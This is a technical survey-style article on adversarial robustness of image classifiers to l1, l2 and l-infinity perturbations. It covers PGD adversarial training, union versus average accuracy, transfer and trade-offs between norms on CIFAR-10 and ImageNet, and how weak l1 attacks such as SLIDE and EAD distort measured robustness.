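# Trade-offs between adversarial robustness to different ℓp perturbation types

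## Norms, perturbation sets and adversarial training

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone slightly alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers study it mostly on image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "truck". An ordinarily trained classifier can be accurate on normal photographs and still mislabel nearly all of them after changes that a person would hardly notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gave an early demonstration in which adding a quickly computed pattern to each image made one network misclassify 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples.

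Training or testing a model against slightly changed inputs requires a definition of "slightly." The usual definition limits the size of the change in some norm, most often ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. A model made robust to changes that are small in one norm often fails against changes that are small in another. Such a failure can mean that robustness did not transfer, that increasing one kind of robustness reduces the other, or that the experimenters measured one of the two badly. Distinguishing these explanations requires some geometry and a few definitions.

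### Three ways to measure a change

CIFAR-10, the dataset behind most of the results in this field, consists of small colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so an image is a list of d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Scale each number to lie between 0 and 1 and the image becomes a vector x in 3,072 dimensions. A perturbation δ is another vector of the same length, and the altered image is x + δ. The norms are three ways of giving δ a length:

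- ‖δ‖1, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.
- ‖δ‖2, the ℓ2 norm, is the square root of the sum of their squares.
- ‖δ‖∞, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest absolute value among them.

Suppose δ raises one value by 0.3, lowers another by 0.4 and leaves the other 3,070 unchanged. Its ℓ1 norm is 0.7, its ℓ2 norm is 0.5 and its ℓ∞ norm is 0.4. These norms are close because δ changes only two values. They differ much more when a change is spread over the whole image.

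A perturbation set is the set of changes δ that an attacker may make to an input. In this literature it is usually an ℓp ball, which contains every δ whose ℓp norm is at most some radius ε. The usual radii on CIFAR-10 are ε1 = 12, ε2 = 0.5 and ε∞ = 8/255 (about 0.031). The last is eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file.

Under ℓ∞, all 3,072 values may change at once, each by at most 8/255, which adds faint noise across the whole image. Under ℓ1, the total change is limited, but the attacker may distribute it anywhere. A total of 12 is enough to turn four black pixels white while leaving the rest of the image unchanged. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, argue that ℓ1 robustness matters because a change that leaves most of the image untouched should not alter the label. The ℓ2 ball allows a change of 0.5 in a single value, about 0.009 in every value, or anything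 in between with the same ℓ2 norm.

| Perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm | Ball it lies in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value shifted by 8/255 | 96.38 | 1.74 | 0.031 | ℓ∞ only |
| Four black pixels turned white | 12 | 3.46 | 1 | ℓ1 only |
| One value shifted by 0.1, a thousand others by 0.015 | 15.1 | 0.48 | 0.1 | ℓ2 only |

None of the three balls contains another, which for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ can be shown by comparing their corners. A corner of the ℓ1 ball puts the whole radius on one coordinate, so it has ℓ∞ norm ε1 and lies outside the ℓ∞ ball whenever ε1 is larger than ε∞. A corner of the ℓ∞ ball moves all d coordinates by ε∞, so it has ℓ1 norm d·ε∞ and lies outside the ℓ1 ball whenever ε1 is smaller than d·ε∞. Neither ball contains the other when ε1 is between these two limits. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, Croce and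 Hein (2022) calculate that the upper limit for CIFAR-10 is 3,072 × 8/255 = 96.38, so the usual ε1 = 12 is well within the range. If ε1 exceeded 96.38, robustness in the ℓ1 ball would imply robustness in the ℓ∞ ball.

In general, for any two norms with p < q, neither ball contains the other when εp lies between εq and d^(1/p − 1/q)·εq. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) gives this condition and also tests how much the overlap between the balls matters in practice. The balls share many perturbations, including all the very small ones. But on normally trained models, at the radii tested, no adversarial example from an ℓ1 attack lay in the ℓ∞ ball and none from an ℓ∞ attack lay in the ℓ1 ball, so a defence against both has to handle two separate sets of adversarial examples.

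The radii are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, takes its thresholds from earlier literature, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same throughout the perturbation set. It uses ε∞ = 8/255 and ε2 = 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and ε∞ = 4/255 for ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger. Its ℓp leaderboards cover ℓ∞ and ℓ2 but not ℓ1. For ImageNet, Croce and Hein's 2022 experiments add ε2 = 2 and ε1 = 255. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses ε∞ = 0.3, ε2 = 2 and ε1 = 10 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which most pixels are black.

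Departures from these values are common. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) used CIFAR-10 radii of 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 2000/255 (about 7.8) for ℓ1, both easier than the later standard. *S2O* (2026) reported CIFAR-10 results at two settings, one with a smaller ℓ∞ radius (2/255) and one with a larger ℓ2 radius (1.5). Robustness figures measured at different radii are not comparable, even on the same dataset.

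### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to lower its average loss L, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Adversarial training instead lowers the loss on the worst permitted version of each image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem. With Δ for the perturbation set and y for the correct label, it reads:

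min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is an attack that holds the network fixed and searches for the permitted perturbation that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation trains the network against the perturbations the attack finds. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the standard method approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the word "descent", the attack follows the gradient upwards to increase the loss. For one image, PGD works as follows.

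1. Pick a random starting perturbation δ inside Δ.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each of the d values, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose.
3. Add to δ a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
4. If δ has left Δ, replace it with the nearest point of Δ. This is the projection. Keep x + δ between 0 and 1 as well.
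5. Go back to the gradient computation, for a fixed number of steps.

The network then trains on x + δ with the original label. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of size 2 within an ℓ∞ radius of 8, with pixel values on a 0-to-255 scale.

The support for this recipe is partly theoretical and partly empirical. Danskin's theorem implies that, for a smooth loss, the gradient at the exact inner maximum gives a descent direction for the outer problem. Neither condition holds here, because common network components make the loss non-smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues still observed that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses were tightly clustered with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. All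 of these restarts were in ℓ∞ balls, so they are evidence only about ℓ∞.

The meaning of "fastest" in the third step depends on the norm, because the norm determines which updates have size α. The attack chooses the v that maximises the inner product of v and g subject to ‖v‖p ≤ α.

- For ℓ∞, each coordinate may move by α whatever the others do, so all of them move: v = α·sign(g). A single step of this kind is the fast gradient sign method of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.
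- For ℓ2, the best step points along the gradient itself, rescaled to length α: v = α·g/‖g‖2.
- For ℓ1, the coordinates share one budget, and a unit of it spent on coordinate i raises the loss by |gi|. The whole step therefore goes to the single coordinate where |gi| is largest.

For a gradient of (0.6, −0.3, 0.2) and α = 1, the steps are (1, −1, 1) for ℓ∞, about (0.86, −0.43, 0.29) for ℓ2 and (1, 0, 0) for ℓ1. An ℓ∞ attack exploits the combined effect of many weak sensitivities, while an ℓ1 attack exploits a few strong ones.

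The exact ℓ1 step is too slow in practice because it changes only one of 3,072 values at a time. Tramèr and Boneh instead moved all the coordinates in the top few percent by gradient size, while Maini and colleagues moved a random number k of them, between 5 and 20, by α/k each. Both methods were shortcuts for speed, but Croce and Hein later found that the pixel range partly justifies them. Each value must stay between 0 and 1, so the steepest step within these limits moves the most sensitive value as far as possible, then the next, until the allowed ℓ1 perturbation is used up. They calculate that such a step on a random image typically changes more than 2ε1 values, which is more than 24 at the usual radius.

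The projections also differ. For ℓ∞, the attack clips each entry to the range from −ε to ε, and for ℓ2, it scales the whole vector down to norm ε. For ℓ1, it subtracts the same amount from every entry's absolute value, stopping at zero, so that the absolute values sum to ε. Projecting (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) onto the ℓ1 ball of radius 1 gives (0.7, 0.3, 0), so the smallest changes become zero and the perturbation stays concentrated on a few values.

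### Robust, average and union accuracy

Robust accuracy is, in principle, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in the set. Computing it exactly is NP-hard for ℓp balls even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note. What researchers report is the share of images that survived the strongest attack they ran, which can only overstate the true figure. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows how much the attack matters. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% after a single gradient-sign step, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20, always within the same radius. (By 2021 the top RobustBench entry had reached 66.56% at ε∞ = 8/255, with the help of extra training data.)

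With several perturbation sets in play there are two ways to sum up. Average accuracy is the mean of the separate robust accuracies. Union accuracy is the share of images that withstand every attack in all the sets, which means counting image by image. The second can be much lower than any of the figures that go into the first. Take a classifier tested on four images, where each attack finds a different weak spot:

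| Image | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| B | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| C | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| D | right | right | right | right |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |

The model's robust accuracy is 75% for every norm, and so its average accuracy is also 75%, but an attacker who can choose the norm fools it on three images out of four. As *S2O* points out, union accuracy can never exceed the lowest single-norm accuracy. The two are equal only when the most damaging attack succeeds on every image that any other attack succeeds on.

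Real models are usually closer to that favourable case than to the table. Tramèr and Boneh found that most images were robust either to all the perturbation types they tried or to none. But the gap still appears. One CIFAR-10 model that Maini and colleagues trained against all three norms together scored 44.9% under ℓ∞, 61.7% under ℓ2 and 39.4% under ℓ1. Its average is 48.7%, but its union accuracy is 34.9%, 4.5 percentage points below its accuracy under ℓ1. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports a union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100 for a model with 28.40% under ℓ1 alone. In *Auto-ART* (2026), a test of ten RobustBench models, the average over norms exceeded the worst case by 11.2 percentage points.

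For security, union accuracy is the measure that matters, because an attacker doesn't have to pick a norm at random. Tramèr and Boneh make this point but keep the average as a clearer measure of the tension between perturbation types. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, use the union as their main measure. However, papers don't all use the term in the same way. *Generalist++* (2025) reports the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracies in a column headed "Union". The four-image classifier would score 75% on that measure.

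Tramèr and Boneh warn that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type of perturbation, may be robust to neither. Combining networks trained separately for each norm therefore may not give high union accuracy. This motivates multi-norm training, which aims to make a single model robust to perturbations from several ℓp balls.

### Failure to transfer and trade-off

Transfer is robustness to one perturbation set gained by training against another. When transfer fails, the model is weak under the norm it was not trained against, but it may have been just as weak without adversarial training. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiments, robust accuracy under ℓ1 attacks was 0% for an ordinary network, 16.4% for one trained against ℓ∞, and 66.2% for one trained against ℓ1. Training against ℓ∞ therefore transferred poorly to ℓ1, but it did not reduce ℓ1 robustness and, if anything, increased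 it.

A trade-off proper is a loss: one kind of robustness goes down as the other goes up. Croce and Hein recorded a clear case in 2022, when they took a large network with strong ℓ∞ robustness and trained it against ℓ1 for three more passes through the data. Its ℓ1 accuracy rose from 8.1% to 70.2% while its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 33.9%. (Its ℓ2 accuracy went up, from 66.9% to 74.7%, so the cost fell on one norm and not on everything else.)

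Papers often use "trade-off" both when training against one attack reduces robustness to another and when robustness to one attack merely fails to transfer to another. Jiang and Singh's example of a trade-off among attacks is that a model trained against ℓ∞ is not robust to ℓ1 or ℓ2, which by itself is only a failure to transfer. They also report an actual trade-off, in which a single pass of ℓ1 training on such a model sharply reduces its ℓ∞ robustness.

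Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, distinguished robustness that fails to transfer from a trade-off between types of robustness. They trained networks on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet and tested them against 32 attacks of five types, covering the three norms, a perturbation based on JPEG compression and an elastic warping of the image. Networks trained against warping resisted it better than they resisted the other attacks, so the robustness did not transfer. Training against strong warping also raised accuracy under strong warping but lowered it under all the other attacks, a trade-off that a test at a single radius would have missed.

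The same experiments show how much conclusions about transfer depend on the radii, so any claim that ℓ∞ robustness transfers to ℓ1 needs to state the radius for each norm. When Kang and colleagues deliberately chose mismatched ranges, the ℓ1 and warping attacks looked stronger than in the full results. They recommend a range that starts where adversarial training barely reduces accuracy and ends where the attack either does substantial damage or would confuse a person.

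Even a careful measurement of a trade-off applies only to the network tested and the way it was trained, and another network might be robust to both perturbation types. Only a proof can rule that out. Tramèr and Boneh prove that ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations are mutually exclusive on a simple artificial task, meaning that no classifier can have an average error across the two perturbation sets lower than that of guessing.

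## How models trained against one norm fare under the others

The simplest way to measure transfer is to train the same network separately against each norm and attack every copy under all three. Croce and Hein (2022) did this in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models*, using CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. They used the usual radii (ε∞ = 8/255, ε2 = 0.5, ε1 = 12) and averaged over three training runs. The entries are percentages of test images classified correctly.

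| Trained against | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| ℓ2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| ℓ1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 |

The standard deviation between runs was at most 1.8 points for any robust accuracy, so the large differences are not noise. Under each attack, the network trained against that attack does best. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 classifies 94.4% of unaltered images correctly but 0.0% under each of the three attacks, so every accuracy under attack in the table is a gain over no adversarial training, though the 6.3% is a small one. The table therefore shows that robustness transfers partially or hardly at all, but it can't show whether gaining one kind of robustness reduces another.

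The three attacks differ in difficulty at these radii, so the percentages below are relative to the accuracy of the network trained against each attack. Under ℓ2 attack, the ℓ∞-trained network reaches 87% and the ℓ1-trained network 94%. Under ℓ∞, the ℓ2-trained network reaches 57% and the ℓ1-trained network 46%. Under ℓ1, the ℓ2-trained network reaches 43% and the ℓ∞-trained network only 11%.

Training against ℓ1 or ℓ∞ gives a good deal of ℓ2 robustness, and training against ℓ2 gives moderate ℓ1 and ℓ∞ robustness. Transfer between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ is worse. Training against ℓ1 provides nearly half of the available ℓ∞ robustness, while training against ℓ∞ provides about a tenth of the available ℓ1 robustness.

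The union column shows how far the attacks break the same images, which can't be read from the separate accuracies. For the ℓ1-trained network, union accuracy equals ℓ∞ accuracy, so practically every image that survived the ℓ∞ attack survived the others too. The ℓ2-trained network's union accuracy is several points below its accuracy under either ℓ1 or ℓ∞, because each of those attacks breaks some images that the other doesn't. Given the spread between runs, ℓ1 and ℓ2 training give about the same union accuracy, and ℓ∞ training gives a much lower one.

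### Stronger networks and larger images

A bigger network helps somewhat. Croce and Hein repeated the experiment with a WideResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers and ten times the usual width:

| Trained against | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 52.0 | 59.7 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| ℓ2 | 35.9 | 70.9 | 36.1 | 31.3 |
| ℓ1 | 30.7 | 65.1 | 61.6 | 30.7 |

The ℓ1-trained and ℓ2-trained networks transfer noticeably better than their smaller counterparts. The ℓ∞-trained network gains less than three points under ℓ1. (The training loss and schedule changed along with the network, so size may not be the whole reason for the improvement.)

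In public models too, years of progress on ℓ∞ robustness brought almost no ℓ1 robustness. Among five ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks released by other groups, accuracy ranged from 50.9% to 65.6% under ℓ∞ but only from 5.0% to 10.8% under ℓ1. The network with the best ℓ∞ accuracy had 8.1% under ℓ1, lower than two of the weaker networks. In the three ℓ2-trained networks, by contrast, ℓ∞ accuracy rose from 29.7% to 43.1% and ℓ1 accuracy from 27.0% to 34.6% as ℓ2 accuracy rose from 70.3% to 81.7%. However, three networks are a small sample, and the best of them was also much larger and used extra data.

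One comparison suggests that the best single training target may not be an ℓp ball. A ResNet-50 trained against a learned measure of visual similarity instead of an ℓp ball had 31.1% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, 62.4% under ℓ2 and 33.6% under ℓ1. Its union accuracy was 27.7%, compared with 23.0% for an ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 and 5.0% for an ℓ∞-trained one. Its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 82.6%, compared with 91.5% for the ℓ2-trained model and 88.7% for the ℓ∞-trained one.

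On ImageNet, ℓ∞-trained networks have almost no ℓ1 robustness. Croce and Hein tested five public models at ε∞ = 4/255, ε2 = 2 and ε1 = 255. Two of them, DeiT-S and XCiT-S, are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate them through attention instead of relying mainly on convolutions. The two ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50s come from different groups.

| Network | Trained against | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack |
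|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (first) | ℓ∞ | 29.8 | 17.7 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 (second) | ℓ∞ | 36.7 | 15.6 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-S | ℓ∞ | 35.6 | 40.1 | 3.1 |
| XCiT-S | ℓ∞ | 41.7 | 45.3 | 2.7 |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2 | 25.0 | 40.5 | 14.0 |

The transformers differ sharply from the convolutional networks under ℓ2. DeiT-S and the second ResNet-50 are within about a point of each other under ℓ∞, but DeiT-S is 24.5 points ahead under ℓ2. How far ℓ∞ robustness carries over to ℓ2 therefore depends heavily on the architecture, or on the training recipe used with it. The choice of model makes little difference under ℓ1, where all four ℓ∞-trained models are at 3.1% or below.

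The radius ε1 = 255 is modest for a 224 by 224 image, since it is enough to turn only 85 black pixels white, or 0.17% of the total. The CIFAR-10 radius can do the same to four of 1,024 pixels, or 0.39%.

### How the results change with the radius

The gap between ℓ1-trained and ℓ∞-trained networks is smaller at smaller radii. Tramèr and Boneh used smaller radii on CIFAR-10 (ε∞ = 4/255, ε1 about 7.8). Their ℓ1-trained network scored 53.4% under ℓ∞, three quarters of the ℓ∞-trained network's 71.0%. The ℓ∞-trained network had a union accuracy of 16.4% and an average of 44.9%, which puts its ℓ1 accuracy at roughly 16 to 19%, about a quarter of the ℓ1-trained network's 66.2%. Robustness transferred better in both directions than in Croce and Hein's experiments, but it still transferred better from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ than from ℓ∞ to ℓ1. The networks and attacks also differed, so the smaller radii may not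 explain all of the improvement.

In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) attacked public CIFAR-10 models at ε1 = 4, a third of the usual radius. Their strongest attack on an ℓ∞-trained XCiT-S fooled it on 28.5% of the images it had classified correctly, leaving a robust accuracy of about 64%. The same attack on an ℓ1-trained ResNet-18 succeeded on 8.65% of correctly classified images, leaving about 80%. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ, but the gap of about 15 points is much smaller than the 53 points between Croce and Hein's two ResNet-18s at ε1 = 12. On ImageNet, an ℓ∞-trained XCiT-S kept a robust accuracy of about 58% at ε1 = 20, whereas Croce and Hein had measured 2.7% at ε1 = 255. The claim that ℓ∞ training gives no ℓ1 robustness therefore holds only at the larger radii people usually test.

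To see which ℓ1 perturbations cause errors, Shirian and colleagues also capped how much any single value could change while keeping the total ℓ1 budget fixed. Against ordinarily trained networks, the attacks kept at least 95% of their success under some cap of 32/255 or less in all 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset. So an ℓ1 attack on an undefended network can spread small changes across many values and still succeed.

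Against the ℓ∞-trained transformers, APGD-ℓ1 (a version of PGD that adapts its step size and the sparsity of its steps) lost more than 5% of its success even under the loosest cap, 64/255. This is expected if ℓ∞ training removes the weakness to small, widespread changes but leaves the weakness to large changes in a few values, which lie outside the ℓ∞ ball. The evidence is mixed, though, because SLIDE, the sparse ℓ1 attack from Tramèr and Boneh's paper, kept its success against the same transformers under a cap of 64/255 on CIFAR-10 and only 4/255 on ImageNet.

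Because so much depends on the radii, Kang and colleagues looked for conclusions that held however one matched the strengths of two attacks. For each of five attack types, they trained a separate ResNet-50 at each of six or seven strengths, each double the one before. One such conclusion was that, across the whole range in which ℓ∞ training was useful, ℓ2 training gave slightly lower accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and higher accuracy under all the others, including ℓ1, JPEG-based and warping attacks. They cautiously concluded that ℓ2 may be the better norm to train against.

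Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 networks agree about the direction but not about the price. There, choosing ℓ2 training over ℓ∞ training costs 20.8 points of ℓ∞ accuracy, which nobody would call slight. The relative size of the balls probably accounts for much of the difference. A corner of the ℓ∞ ball has an ℓ2 norm of √d·ε∞, so one can ask how far towards that corner the ℓ2 ball reaches:

- In the pairs of radii that Kang and colleagues compared, it reaches 77% of the way, and the loss of ℓ∞ accuracy was slight.
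- Croce and Hein's ℓ2-trained ImageNet network had a training radius of 3, which reaches 49% of the way. It scores 25.0% under ℓ∞, against 29.8% for the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 from the same group.
- On CIFAR-10 the usual ε2 of 0.5 reaches only 29% of the way, and ℓ∞ accuracy falls from 48.1% to 27.3%.

Three data points from different datasets don't establish a general rule, but they suggest that some of the poor transfer from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 comes from the small standard ℓ2 radius.

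Rankings of models are just as sensitive. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested 30 public models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, under ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0 (the number of places changed), regardless of the norm each was trained on. Twenty-two of the models were ℓ∞-trained and one was ℓ1-trained, which fairly reflects where the field has put its effort. For each image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that fools the model, which gives the robust accuracy at every radius rather than at one fixed radius.

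Moving the ℓ2 radius away from RobustBench's value shifted 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models by at least five places in the ranking. A multi-norm model from Maini and colleagues and a leading ℓ∞-trained model swapped places under ℓ2 at a radius above 0.5. Only one pair of ℓ∞ curves was found to cross beyond the standard radius. A claim that one model is more robust than another under a norm neither was trained on is therefore of little use without the radius.

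### Fine-tuning from one norm to another

None of this shows that gaining robustness to one ℓp norm requires giving up robustness to another. Training can only reduce robustness that the baseline already had, and an ordinary network has none under these norms at the usual radii.

Kang and colleagues' warping experiments included ordinarily trained models as a baseline for perturbations outside the ℓp norms. Croce and Hein made a similar comparison with adversarially chosen fog. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 classified 47.3% of foggy images correctly, compared with 36.0% after ℓ∞ training, 35.6% after ℓ1 training and 44.9% after ℓ2 training. Part of the drop reflects lower accuracy on clean images, which fell from 94.4% to 81.9% with ℓ∞ training.

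The way to get a baseline for the ℓp norms is to fine-tune a network that is already robust to one norm, which means continuing to train it against another. Croce and Hein did this for three passes through the CIFAR-10 training data. Their largest network was WideResNet-70-16.

| Network | Training | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ∞ | 65.6 | 66.9 | 8.1 |
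| | ℓ∞, then ℓ2 | 47.4 | 80.0 | 34.0 |
| | ℓ∞, then ℓ1 | 33.9 | 74.7 | 70.2 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ2 | 43.1 | 81.7 | 34.6 |
| | ℓ2, then ℓ∞ | 58.5 | 73.5 | 11.4 |
| | ℓ2, then ℓ1 | 29.2 | 75.7 | 68.9 |
| ResNet-18 | ℓ1 | 22.0 | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| | ℓ1, then ℓ∞ | 44.2 | 66.6 | 25.4 |
| | ℓ1, then ℓ2 | 31.0 | 69.8 | 39.7 |

Moving a network from ℓ∞ to ℓ1, or the reverse, lowers its accuracy under the norm it was first trained against. Moving the large ℓ∞-trained network to ℓ1 roughly halves its ℓ∞ accuracy, and moving the ResNet-18 from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ raises its ℓ∞ accuracy by 22.2 points but lowers its ℓ1 accuracy by 34.9. The figures come from 1,000 test images, which gives a sampling error of about 1.5 points, much too small to explain these changes.

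The networks first trained against ℓ2 are perhaps more informative, because they had a fair amount of robustness to both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ without having trained directly against either. Further training against ℓ∞ raised ℓ∞ accuracy by 15.4 points but lowered ℓ1 accuracy by 23.2. Training against ℓ1 instead raised ℓ1 accuracy by 34.3 points but lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 13.9. ℓ2 accuracy fell much less, by 8.2 and 6.0 points respectively. Whichever norm a network was first trained against, the sharpest conflict is between ℓ1 and ℓ∞. In the other two networks, switching from one of these norms to the other even raised ℓ2 accuracy.

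The same pattern appears on ImageNet after a single pass of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the ℓ∞-trained XCiT-S against ℓ1 raised its robust accuracy under ℓ1 from 2.7% to 33.9% but lowered it under ℓ∞ from 41.7% to 25.2%. The ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 started at 25.0% under ℓ∞ and 14.0% under ℓ1. Fine-tuning it against ℓ∞ changed those figures to 31.5% and 7.5%, while fine-tuning it against ℓ1 changed them to 18.0% and 28.7%.

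Some of these losses may be ordinary forgetting rather than a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness, because ℓ1 fine-tuning includes no ℓ∞ attacks and so doesn't reward keeping ℓ∞ robustness. Croce and Hein also fine-tuned the same ℓ∞-trained WideResNet-70-16 against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks together. Its accuracy was then 54.3% under ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 33.9% after fine-tuning on ℓ1 alone, and 58.3% under ℓ1 attacks, compared with 70.2%. Joint fine-tuning therefore avoided about two thirds of the ℓ∞ loss, but reduced the ℓ1 gain by 11.9 points. The remaining ℓ∞ loss looks more like a real trade-off, at least for this network and this short training.

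### A 2026 test of ten leaderboard models

Public ℓ∞-trained models have improved since 2022, and *Auto-ART* evaluated some of them more recently under other norms. It tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboard, with ℓ∞ accuracies from 43.21% to 71.07%. On average, a model's mean accuracy over several kinds of attack was 12.3 percentage points below its ℓ∞ accuracy, and its accuracy under the worst of them was 23.5 points below. The paper reports that these models were least robust to ℓ1 attacks, which is consistent with the results above.

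The 23.5-point drop does not fit Croce and Hein's measurements. The ten models average about 64% under ℓ∞, so this drop would leave them at about 40% in their worst norm. Croce and Hein measured 5.0% to 10.8% under ℓ1 for their five ℓ∞-trained networks. One of the ten models is the WideResNet-70-16 that they fine-tuned, and by their measurements its drop from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 is 57.5 points.

The design of the test probably explains the discrepancy. Its ℓ1 radii were 1, 3, 5 and 10, all below the usual 12, and Shirian and colleagues' results show that ℓ1 attacks are much milder at such sizes. Its only ℓ1 attack was EAD, a method from 2018, whereas Croce and Hein used APGD, from a newer family of attacks that had outperformed earlier ones under ℓ1. The paper also reports the gap between average and worst-case robustness inconsistently, as 23.5 points in the abstract and 11.2 in the results section.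 The test is decent evidence that newer ℓ∞-trained models are still weakest under ℓ1, but its 23.5-point figure probably understates how far they fall at the standard radius.

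## How weak attacks distort the measured trade-off

*Auto-ART* uses EAD as its only ℓ1 attack, which matters because weak attacks always overestimate robust accuracy. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein ran EAD on an ℓ∞-trained WideResNet-28-10 at ε1 = 12 and measured a robust accuracy of 26.2%. With a stronger set of attacks, they measured 8.3% on the same network.

A trade-off is a difference between two robust accuracies, so a weak attack can distort it in either direction. Suppose a network's true robust accuracy under some norm changes from A to B when the training method is changed, and the attack gives values that are too high by a and b. The measured loss is (A + a) − (B + b), which is the true loss, A − B, plus a − b. If the attack is weaker against the network trained with the new method, b is larger than a and a real trade-off can disappear, while if it is weaker against the original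 network, the experiment can show a trade-off that doesn't exist.

### Attacks in the ℓ1 ball

The problem is worst for ℓ1, where the steepest PGD step changes only one value. Tramèr and Boneh designed the sparse ℓ1 descent attack (SLIDE) to move many values at once. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
2. Ignore any value that is already at 0 or 1 and that the gradient would push further out.
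3. Select the values with the largest gradients in absolute terms. The usual setting on CIFAR-10 is the top 1%, or 31 values.
4. Move all the selected values by the same amount, each in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Project the perturbation back onto the ℓ1 ball and clip the image to the pixel range.

On undefended networks, SLIDE raised the loss far more than the one-value step did. It also far outperformed the ℓ1 attack that Kang and colleagues proposed, so their ℓ1 accuracies may be somewhat too high. The steps in that attack shrink quickly, which gives the first few too much weight.

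SLIDE's weakness is that the user has to fix the share of input values it changes. Croce and Hein varied this share on twelve CIFAR-10 networks and found that the best setting differed between them. Their own attack, APGD-ℓ1, adjusts the share as it runs. The table shows two of the networks at ε1 = 12, with 100 steps per attack.

| Attack | ℓ1-trained ResNet-18 | ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
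| SLIDE, top 10% of values | 65.7 | 59.4 | 6.3 |
| SLIDE, top 1% | 66.6 | 14.2 | 52.4 |
| SLIDE, top 0.1% | 74.5 | 34.0 | 40.5 |
| APGD-ℓ1 | 61.3 | 8.0 | 53.3 |

With the 10% setting, an experimenter would conclude that ℓ∞ training gives nearly as much ℓ1 robustness as ℓ1 training. The setting barely affects the ℓ1-trained network's score but changes the ℓ∞-trained network's score by 45 points. This is plausible because attack steps that spread a small change over 307 values resemble the perturbations that ℓ∞ training already defends against.

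SLIDE and the ℓ1 attack of Maini and colleagues also can waste much of the permitted change, because they project onto the ℓ1 ball first and then clip to the range from 0 to 1. For example, suppose an attack with a radius of 0.5 proposes to increase two pixel values, 0.9 and 0.5, by 0.6 and 0.5. The projection reduces the increases to 0.3 and 0.2. Clipping then cuts the first to 0.1, because 0.9 can't rise above 1, so the attack uses only 0.3 of the radius. The nearest point that satisfies both limits has increases of 0.1 and 0.4, which use the whole radius. Croce and Hein show how to compute this exact projection in essentially the same time. In their simulations, the waste was greatest for steps that changed fewer than 50 values, and SLIDE usually changes 31.

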